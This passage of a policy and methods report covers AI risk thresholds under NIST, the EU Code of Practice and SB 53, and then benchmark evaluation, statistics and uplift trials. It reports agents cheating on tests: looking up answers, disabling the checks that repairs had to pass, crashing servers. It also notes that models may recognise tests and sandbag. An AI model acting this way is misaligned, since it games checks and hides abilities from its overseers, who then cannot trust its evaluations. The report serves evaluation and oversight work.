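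SB 53 requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but does not say how probable the harm has to be. The phrase could describe a one-in-ten chance and perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance, which for a billion-dollar incident would mean expected losses of $100 million and $1 million. Large developers also choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and must explain them in their frameworks.

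### A cyberattack under the three documents

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, is preparing a more capable model. Its staff worry about ransomware attacks, in which criminals break into a network, such as a hospital's, encrypt its files and demand payment.

The cyber misuse appendix in NIST's guide gives Tarn a way to estimate the added harm, or marginal risk. A model can let the same criminals attempt more attacks (automation), make each attempt more likely to succeed (attainment), or let less skilled people join in (accessibility). Suppose this kind of crime costs victims $2 billion a year, and Tarn's tests suggest that the model could take over work that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack would then take 80% as long, so the same criminals could attempt 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If the damage grows in proportion, the marginal risk is 0.25 ×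 $2 billion, or $500 million a year.

The dollar figures are invented, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the same 20% in its illustration. It warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be so simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the estimate, or cheaper attacks may attract new criminals, which would raise it. For rare disasters, the appendix suggests multiplying the impact by the *increase* in likelihood that the model causes.

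If Tarn's safeguards prevented four-fifths of the added harm, $100 million of harm a year would remain. The guide contains no figure to compare this with, so a cautious company could cancel the release, a bolder one could go ahead, and both could say they had followed the method.

Under the Code of Practice, Tarn would need to define a measurable tier. It might set the tier at taking over a simulated network of 30 machines, working alone, in at least three out of ten attempts. The new model succeeds twice, which is below the tier. But outsiders will probably get better results from the model after release than Tarn's testers did, so Tarn applies its safety margin and treats the tier as reached. It can still release the model if it can show that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Tarn chose the number of machines, the required success rate and the size of the margin itself, because the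 Code doesn't specify them.

Much of the ransomware scenario would fall outside California's SB 53. Criminals who use the model as an assistant are supervising it, so the cyberattack clause would not obviously apply. Tarn shouldn't rely too heavily on that argument, since a court might not regard pressing "start" as meaningful oversight. A thousand attacks that cost $500,000 each also add up to only $500 million, and they are not a single incident. Tarn would need a different scenario, such as a model that spreads through hospital networks on its own and does more than $1 billion in damage. The network test would still be useful, but a test of how well the model coaches a novice hacker would matter much less under SB 53 than under NIST's guide and the Code.

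| | NIST AI 800-1 | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does helping human hackers count? | Yes | Yes, if it enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Not obviously |
| Who sets the capability threshold? | Developer | Provider | Developer |
| Number in the text | None | None | Size of the harm only |
| If the risk is too high | Consider changing or delaying the release | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable | Do what the published framework promises |

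### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

Even a numerical threshold can leave its author a lot of discretion. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as a voluntary framework, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than people can test for them.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise have taken two. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to produce further acceleration.

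In August 2026 Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic had given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, a private version of the report. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version, though most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The uncertainty in such an estimate is much larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. The baseline is the progress Anthropic would have made without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and lowering it by 2% would raise 1.97 to 2.01.

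Anthropic then gave a different answer in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In an amendment of 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the next amendment, on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had reported in a safety report that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because, under the policy, expectations about future models count towards meeting the threshold.

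Counting them is sensible, because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time a benchmark shows it, and a company that waited for proof would act late. Anthropic also chose the more cautious reading. But outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Zinner notes that the filing does not name the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or a date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public would have been just as poorly placed to object if Anthropic had decided that it did not expect a doubling.

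Anthropic also set the consequences of crossing the threshold. The plans in its policy include recording critical development work, using AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff and models, and testing more systematically whether models behave as intended. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

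### Who should set the number

The main argument for leaving thresholds to developers is that regulators don't yet know what good ones would be. The U.S. AI Safety Institute concedes much of this in its list of unsolved problems: performance on one task may be a poor guide to performance on another, and a model that looks dangerous in a low-cost test may not be in a realistic one. A law that set the limit at 50% on a particular hacking test would soon be out of date, and the same model could score above or below the limit depending on the tools its testers provided. SIIA, an association of software and information companies, asked NIST to label practices as "aspirational" where nobody could yet give technical guidance on them. The measurement problem is real, though SIIA's members also have an interest in lighter expectations.

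Governments set numerical thresholds for training computation, but these only determine which developers a law covers. American agencies are responsible for a classified threshold for models' cyber abilities. Officials with enough expertise can therefore try to set a capability threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether a classified one is any good.

A counterargument is that developers can move the thresholds they set, and will be most tempted to do so when a valuable model is about to cross one. Anthropic brought three versions of its policy into effect in the ten weeks from 29 April to 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can tighten a threshold as well as loosen it, and a company that could never revise one would be stuck with its early mistakes. SB 53 lets developers revise their thresholds,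 even to loosen them, but a large developer must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to loosen a threshold quietly.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. The first is how much risk the public should bear, a political decision in which AI companies have a large financial stake and no special authority. The second is which test result corresponds to that much risk, a technical decision about which developers usually have the best information. A legislature could make the first decision and leave developers to make and defend the second. SB 53 partly does this by specifying a size of harm, and a later law could add a maximum probability, such as one in 10,000 per year.

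No current test could show that a model meets such a limit, but the limit would still require a developer to set out its reasoning in a form that others could challenge. Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in reasoning of this kind. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk.

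## Running benchmark tests and stating their uncertainty

Once a developer has set a threshold, it needs a measurement to compare against it. The first usually comes from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Software asks the questions and marks the replies, so benchmarks cost less to run than most other tests. The result is typically a single percentage, which can mislead because the questions may measure the wrong ability, the testers may have set the model up badly, the model may have cheated, or the score may reflect luck. NIST's AI 800-2 covers choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, and its AI 800-3 deals with the role of luck.

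### The nine practices in NIST AI 800-2

NIST released AI 800-2 as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names the main readers as technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. NIST appears not to have published a final version. *Best Practice*, a July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still cites the draft. The draft's nine practices fall into three stages.

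The first stage is to define the evaluation's purpose. Under Practice 1.1, evaluators write down how people will use the results and which underlying ability, or *construct*, the test should measure (summarised in Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). "Is the model dangerous?" is a poor objective because no set of questions could answer it. "Can the model break into a web server through a known flaw, without human help?" is better because an evaluator can check whether the tasks match it.

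The objective also determines which statistic to report. A company buying a coding assistant mostly wants to know how well it does on average, but an attacker can try again after each failure. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. NIST lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice, and says that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case.

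Practice 1.2 is to choose benchmarks and record whether each measures the ability being tested directly or is only a proxy. A multiple-choice quiz on virology is a proxy for the ability to help someone in a laboratory, since a model can know the facts and still give poor advice when a culture dies. Smith reports that NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with answers a program can verify. They work less well where scoring is subjective or a person works alongside the model.

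In the middle stage, evaluators design the *protocol* (Practice 2.1), which covers everything about how the test runs, from the wording of the instructions to the number of attempts. NIST gives four principles: comparability between models, resemblance to real use, control of costs, and getting good performance out of the model. These often conflict. For example, identical instructions make two models easier to compare, but one may do worse only because the wording suits the other.

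When the test subject is an *agent*, a model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task, evaluators must also choose a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), set limits on time and money, and decide when a run should stop. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from an organisation that works on AI credentials, praises this part of the draft as thorough. Internet access is a particularly important setting because an agent with a browser can search for the answers. The remaining practices in this stage cover writing the code, running the tests and tracking results, and debugging.

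The last stage is analysis and reporting. Evaluators should state the uncertainty of a score (Practice 3.1), because the score could change if the model answered the same questions again or was given a different set. NIST warns that a statistical analysis may leave out other sources of variation, such as the format of the instructions. Under Practice 3.2, evaluators consider publishing the result for each question as well as the total, and NIST describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Practice 3.3 is to make only qualified claims, such as "the model solved 72% of these 200 tasks without internet access" rather than "the model cannot hack".

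### What commenters wanted changed

The draft is mainly about what a model can do. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should treat reliability as a separate objective. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks might fail on the same 30% every time, in which case its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. Another agent with the same accuracy might fail on different tasks each time, so that nobody knows which ones to withhold.

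The researchers propose measuring four things: whether an agent behaves consistently over repeated runs, whether it handles changes such as a reworded request, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures cause. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers used few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary.

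The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that was confident and correct but was marked wrong looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks without known errors, self-knowledge scores improved for almost every agent.

The argument for reliability is strongest when a business is deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised. Someone trying to misuse a model can retry, so they care less about consistency. But repeated runs are useful in both cases, because an evaluator who tries each task once can easily conclude that a model is incapable of a task it would complete 10% of the time. The researchers want NIST to make repetition a basic requirement of the protocol, while the draft presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

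Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected to the draft's scope in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The letter draws on a test by the National Fair Housing Alliance, its first signatory, of whether language models steer homebuyers by race. The groups argue that evaluators make their most important decisions when they choose what to measure, since a well-run test can miss discrimination that nobody chose to look for. They want NIST to recommend testing for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes, and to support benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and employment.

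Several of the alliance's proposals would "require" a step or make it "mandatory", but a NIST guide has no power to do that. Its practical experience is still relevant well beyond housing. People who read the raw data found invented facts and faulty instructions that the automated scoring had missed. The alliance also worried that a company might retire the language model that marked the answers, which would break the test. Evaluators of biological weapons risk have the same problem if they rely on a commercial model to mark answers.

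The Box Commons objected that NIST gives no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. This gap affects any developer that keeps updating a model after release.

### The International Network's version

The International Network completed its first document on best practice around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Network members wrote it to complement AI 800-2, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that other countries reached the same conclusions independently. CAISI had hosted the Network's talks on the subject in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) described the preliminary consensus there as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, including the AI 800-2 draft.

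The intended readers are outside evaluators, often with small budgets, who run benchmarks built by others. Much of the advice is about avoiding wasted work. Evaluators should check whether a benchmark is *saturated*, meaning the best models all score too highly for it to distinguish between them. They should start with small runs and keep full logs. If a language model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the company hosting the model is running a degraded version.

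The International Network's document omits much of what matters for dangerous abilities, including red-teaming, assessments that need subject experts, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies with human participants. NIST now has a separate draft on studies with human participants. Much of the document's advice applies to agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for the extra problems agents raise.

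It also excludes building new benchmarks and interpreting results. NIST's newer draft on building benchmarks, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). To interpret results, an evaluator would still have to use the last stage of AI 800-2.

### Getting a model's best performance

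A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that its testers failed to bring it out. Suppose a marking program accepts only a bare number, and the model answers in full sentences. The model will score close to zero until someone instructs it to give only the number. Elicitation means finding and removing such obstacles, and giving the model the tools, instructions and reasoning time that help it do well. In a safety test, too little elicitation is dangerous because criminals may later try harder than the testers did.

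Careless elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers try fifty sets of instructions on the same questions and report the best result, they have partly just picked the luckiest one. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three groups that do not overlap:

- two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour by hand
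- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the instructions and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which the testers don't look at until the tuning is over

The percentages are a rule of thumb. The number of questions available for tuning is usually what matters, so evaluators can keep a bigger share of a large benchmark for the final score.

Evaluators also need to record the settings used to produce a score. More reasoning effort generally improves results but costs more. Companies hosting the same model may set different limits on input length, or store the model's weights less precisely to save memory. Answers can vary from run to run even at "temperature zero", the setting meant to remove randomness, because the host's computers process requests in batches. Evaluators should also say whether the safeguards were on.

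Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice have committed to standards for their tests. The International Network notes that, under Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter, model evaluations must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must come from the ability under test and not from a flaw in the method, it must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to repeat it.

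The same appendix requires signatories to use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, to limit the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities or being deceived by it. Their elicitation must also at least match what realistic misusers could achieve. For example, if organised criminals could easily give a model tools, a provider worried about them couldn't rely on a test without tools. But the Code doesn't set a number of attempts or a budget, so a provider and the AI Office could still disagree about whether a test was good enough.

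### Questions the model has already seen

Many benchmarks are on the internet, where developers also collect training text. If a model's training data included the questions, the model may recall the answers, and its score is then a poor measure of how it would handle new problems. This problem, called *contamination*, raises scores, while weak elicitation lowers them, so a developer could make both errors and still get a plausible score.

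The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme on this principle, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The programme uses blind test data, which the models have not been shown in advance. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST is starting with large vision language models, which take in images as well as text.

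Secrecy has drawbacks. The International Network advises evaluators to inspect a benchmark's questions by hand where they can, but outsiders can't do that with blind data, so they have to trust NIST that the questions are sound and measure something useful. A company that runs a model on its own servers also receives every question an evaluator sends, so the test data stays secret only if the company deletes the questions or the evaluator keeps writing new ones. Keeping questions secret also doesn't correct weak elicitation.

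### Agents that cheat

An agent can also find the answers during the test. CAISI used an AI tool to search transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman, who work there, published examples in late 2025. They count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the test works. NIST explains that the model need not have broken an explicit rule, because the score is misleading either way.

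CAISI sorts the cases into *solution contamination*, where the model finds information that gives away the solution, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | What models did | Type | Share of runs solved by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking exercises | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
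| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that a repair had to pass | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench, attacks on known flaws | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These figures depend on AI reviewers. Each reviewer receives the transcript and information about the intended solution, then gives any suspected cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10. NIST counted cases with an average score of at least 5. On Cybench, it identified three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by OpenAI's o3, and none by the other models tested, although some models had more attempts than others.

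Newer models may cheat more often than these low rates suggest. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. That figure isn't directly comparable with CAISI's, which covers only runs that a model solved by cheating. In a study that NIST cites, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made common benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly. More capable models generally cheated more, and some leading models cheated on most of the tasks.

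Even a rate of 4.8% can matter near a threshold. If a model scored 77% and 4.8 points of that came from crashing servers, its score for the intended skill would be 72.2%, which is below a 75% threshold. The evaluator should still record the crashes, because finding an unplanned way to disable a server is a worrying ability, even if it isn't the one the test was meant to measure.

To detect and prevent cheating, CAISI suggests reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes, stating the rules in the instructions, and agreeing on which tools an agent may use for each benchmark. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up answers, but it also makes the test less realistic because real attackers have internet access. Reviewers find cheating more easily when they have the official solutions in a consistent format, but published solutions may end up in the next model's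 training data. NIST suggests that benchmark developers could share solutions only on request.

### Models that recognise a test

Test questions are often recognizable as tests. They may involve an invented company, tidy files and a goal with exactly one solution. A model that detects such cues might follow rules more carefully than it would with a real user, or it might hide an ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

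Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. Evaluators can search transcripts for such remarks, and the International Network recommends reporting them with the results and discussing how they might affect validity. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and measuring this is still an open research problem, so evaluators can't show that a model didn't recognise a test.

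This makes low scores harder to interpret than high ones. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has the ability, regardless of how it interpreted the situation. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may be withholding it. Developers mostly rely on low scores, the weaker evidence, to justify releasing a model.

Running the same test more often reduces random error but corrects none of these failures. A model that cheats on one task in twenty will probably keep doing so, and the average will converge on the wrong score.

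### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in final form in February 2026, distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, of which the benchmark contains a sample. Safety thresholds nearly always concern generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the benchmark's tasks.

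A model's average score can estimate its performance both on a fixed benchmark and on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents. The model might answer the same question differently next time, which makes both estimates uncertain. The estimate for the wider class is also uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark.

NIST's *New Report*, the announcement that accompanied AI 800-3, charts models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The chart includes 95% confidence intervals, ranges calculated so that about 95 in 100 of them would contain the true value. The intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider class of similar questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider class. A company could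 truthfully announce that its model beat a rival on GPQA-Diamond without having good evidence that the model is better at science questions in general.

Many evaluators calculate the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty, by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST found that this gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, though more runs per question can narrow them. For benchmark accuracy, the intervals are too wide. An evaluator who uses the formula without saying which accuracy it refers to may therefore overstate the uncertainty of the result.

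### What mixed models add

NIST recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, or GLMMs, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A GLMM can estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version:

log(odds of a correct answer) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has an ability of 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0, the odds are e^1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of a correct answer. For a question with a difficulty of 2, the chance falls to 27%. The method is "mixed" because it treats some quantities as fixed and others as random. Here it treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, so an evaluator can generalize to questions outside the benchmark.

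Keller and colleagues applied the method to simulated data and to the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). When the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) suited the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from the simpler methods but had narrower intervals.

It also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People and AI models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may be wrong. Either way, a developer that bases a danger threshold on tasks experts consider hard should check whether those tasks are also hard for models.

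GLMMs can also split the variation in scores into variation *between* questions (the model does better on some than on others) and variation *within* questions (it is inconsistent on the same one). A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data involving penguins and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. Adding questions would therefore do relatively more to reduce uncertainty about the wider class of questions for the penguin task, while repeated runs would help relatively more for the logic task.

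A GLMM produces narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions, for example about how difficulty is distributed. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the extra precision is false. The method includes ways to check some of them, but a small evaluator without a statistician may do better with a simple average and an interval that doesn't understate the uncertainty.

CAISI already publishes results on a similar scale. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, includes a chart on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. With 400 more points, a model that had a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance. NIST (2026) printed 95% intervals on the chart, so readers can see how much of a gap between scores might be due to chance.

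### A 72% score and a 75% threshold

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, has decided to add safeguards if a model can solve 75% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Its benchmark has 200 of these tasks, and its new model solves 72% of them.

Each task has some chance of the model solving it. Suppose the variance of those chances from task to task, the between-question variance *B*, is 0.15. The within-question variance *W*, which reflects the model's inconsistency on a single task, averages 0.0516. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two add up to the total variance, which is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the 95% margins are approximately:

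- fixed benchmark: 1.96 × √(*W* / (*n* × *k*))
- wider class: 1.96 × √((*B* + *W* / *k*) / *n*)

For one run on the fixed benchmark, this gives 1.96 × √(0.0516 / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. For the wider class it gives 1.96 × √(0.2016 / 200) = 0.062, or 6.2 points.

| Runs of each question | These 200 tasks | All tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% ± 3.1 (68.9% to 75.1%) | 72% ± 6.2 (65.8% to 78.2%) |
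| 10 | 72% ± 1.0 (71.0% to 73.0%) | 72% ± 5.5 (66.5% to 77.5%) |

After ten runs that still average 72%, Tarn can be confident that the model scores below 75% on these 200 tasks, but not on tasks of this kind in general, which its threshold covers. More runs would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number, the margin of error for tasks of this kind would still be 1.96 × √(0.15 / 200), or about 5.4 points.

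Tarn needs more questions. Ten runs of 200 questions produce 2,000 answers and a margin of 5.5 points. Asking 2,000 different questions once each would produce as many answers but a margin of 2.0 points, and a score of 72% would then be clearly below the threshold. However, good hacking tasks take experts a long time to write, while another run needs only computing time. One run per question also wouldn't separate *B* from *W*, so Tarn would need some repeated runs to know both.

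Careful elicitation makes the shortage worse. The International Network's rule of thumb is to keep 25% of the questions for the final score, which would leave Tarn only 50 of its 200. The margin for the wider class after one run would then be 12.4 points, so a score of 72% would be compatible with anything from about 60% to 84%. With a benchmark this small, Tarn would do better to tune the model on similar tasks from elsewhere and save all 200 questions for the final test.

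Tarn also has to decide in advance what to do when the interval includes the 75% threshold. It could add the safeguards unless the whole interval is below 75%, or add them only if the whole interval is above 75%. The choice depends on whether an unnecessary safeguard is worse than a missing one, which can't be settled by statistics. If Tarn has signed the Code of Practice, the safety margin that the Code requires for weak tests supports the first, more cautious rule.

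Tarn should also fix the confidence level in advance. After one run on the fixed benchmark, the upper end of the 95% interval is 75.1%, just above the threshold. The upper end of a 90% interval, an equally acceptable choice, is 74.6%, which is below it.

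## Measuring how much a model helps people do harmful tasks

Tarn's benchmark measures how well its model hacks on its own. But in many of the scenarios that worry developers, a person is using the model, and that person might have succeeded without it or might fail even with it. An *uplift study* directly tests how much the model helps. Researchers give one group of people the model and a similar group only the resources they would otherwise have had, then compare how well the two groups do on the same task.

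### Why a benchmark score is a poor guide to uplift

A model's own score can overstate what people will achieve with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best performance.

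The score can also understate how much a model helps people. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent attack a test network by itself for eight hours, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. When people worked with the same model, more of them found weaknesses in internal machines than people working without it. A developer that had tested only the agent would have missed the help the model gave people.

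Even a perfectly accurate benchmark has no comparison group, so a model can score high while adding little to what a novice could have found with a search engine.

People also use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a RAND paper applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI, while UK AISI ties it to helping bad actors do real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.

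### The NIST draft

NIST covers automated benchmarks and uplift in separate documents. The one on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is a draft open for comment until February 2027, so any of its practices may still change.

*Principles and Guidelines*, written by researchers outside government, contains 33 guidelines for *randomised controlled trials*, which randomly assign who gets the AI. The guidelines, which have no official status, draw on fields with more experience of such trials, including medicine, psychology and economics.

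### Designing a study

The developer first decides which kind of attacker it is worried about. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum level of knowledge for participants for each type of weapon, and a minimum for every type except nuclear weapons. Biology participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The results therefore apply to people with a little training, and much less to complete beginners or specialists.

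The comparison group usually gets the internet without AI, which takes some effort to arrange because search engines now show AI answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the comparison group still reported occasional use of AI, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. If many people in a comparison group secretly use AI, the study will underestimate how much the model helps.

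Evaluators can also compare a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison suits a developer that wants to know what its new model adds to those already on the market. But a developer that only compares each model with the last one can miss a large cumulative increase. If five successive models each add 20%, the total increase is a factor of 1.2^5, or about 2.5.

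Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a safe substitute. Participants can write a plan for experts to grade, practise similar skills on harmless materials, or attack an isolated network. Plans cost the least, but one that graders rate highly may still fail in a laboratory. Laboratory work is more realistic but needs more safeguards. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly to collect data and keep them safe. Hong and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, trained everyone in laboratory safety, and had an outside advisory board consider the risks of publishing.

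They also used models without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Testing without the filters shows what the models could contribute if an attacker got past them. To measure how much help its released product gives, a developer would leave the filters on. Ideally, it would test both versions.

Researchers should decide what counts as success, and register that decision publicly, before they see any results. Otherwise they can search the data for a favourable comparison. If a model has no effect and a team makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95^20). *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would cut that chance to about 10%. Assessors also shouldn't know which group a participant was in. Hong and colleagues mixed the two groups' samples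 before assessing them.

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report the size of the effect with its interval and to limit their claims to the people, task and AI system they studied. It says that studies often leave out the model version, the settings or departures from the original plan.

### What published trials have found

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial on hands-on biology. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to use either leading models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

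The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

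Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

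Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written tasks. In their study of 57 novices, people with models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets with an expert baseline, novices with models outscored experts who had no AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The design was less rigorous than a full randomised trial because ten participants alternated between working with and without models.

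The two biology studies used models from the same period, so the difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between their results. Models are good at answering questions, but laboratory work also depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that relied only on the computer-based study would probably overestimate the risk from novices in a laboratory. Relying only on the laboratory trial could easily lead it to underestimate how much models help with planning and troubleshooting.

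Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested a model before its release by asking non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes met the study's criteria for expert-level, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological area.

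Their study measured separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. To measure the latter, one group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could be partly due to the extra day. Adding a fourth group that revised its plans on a second day without the model would fix this.

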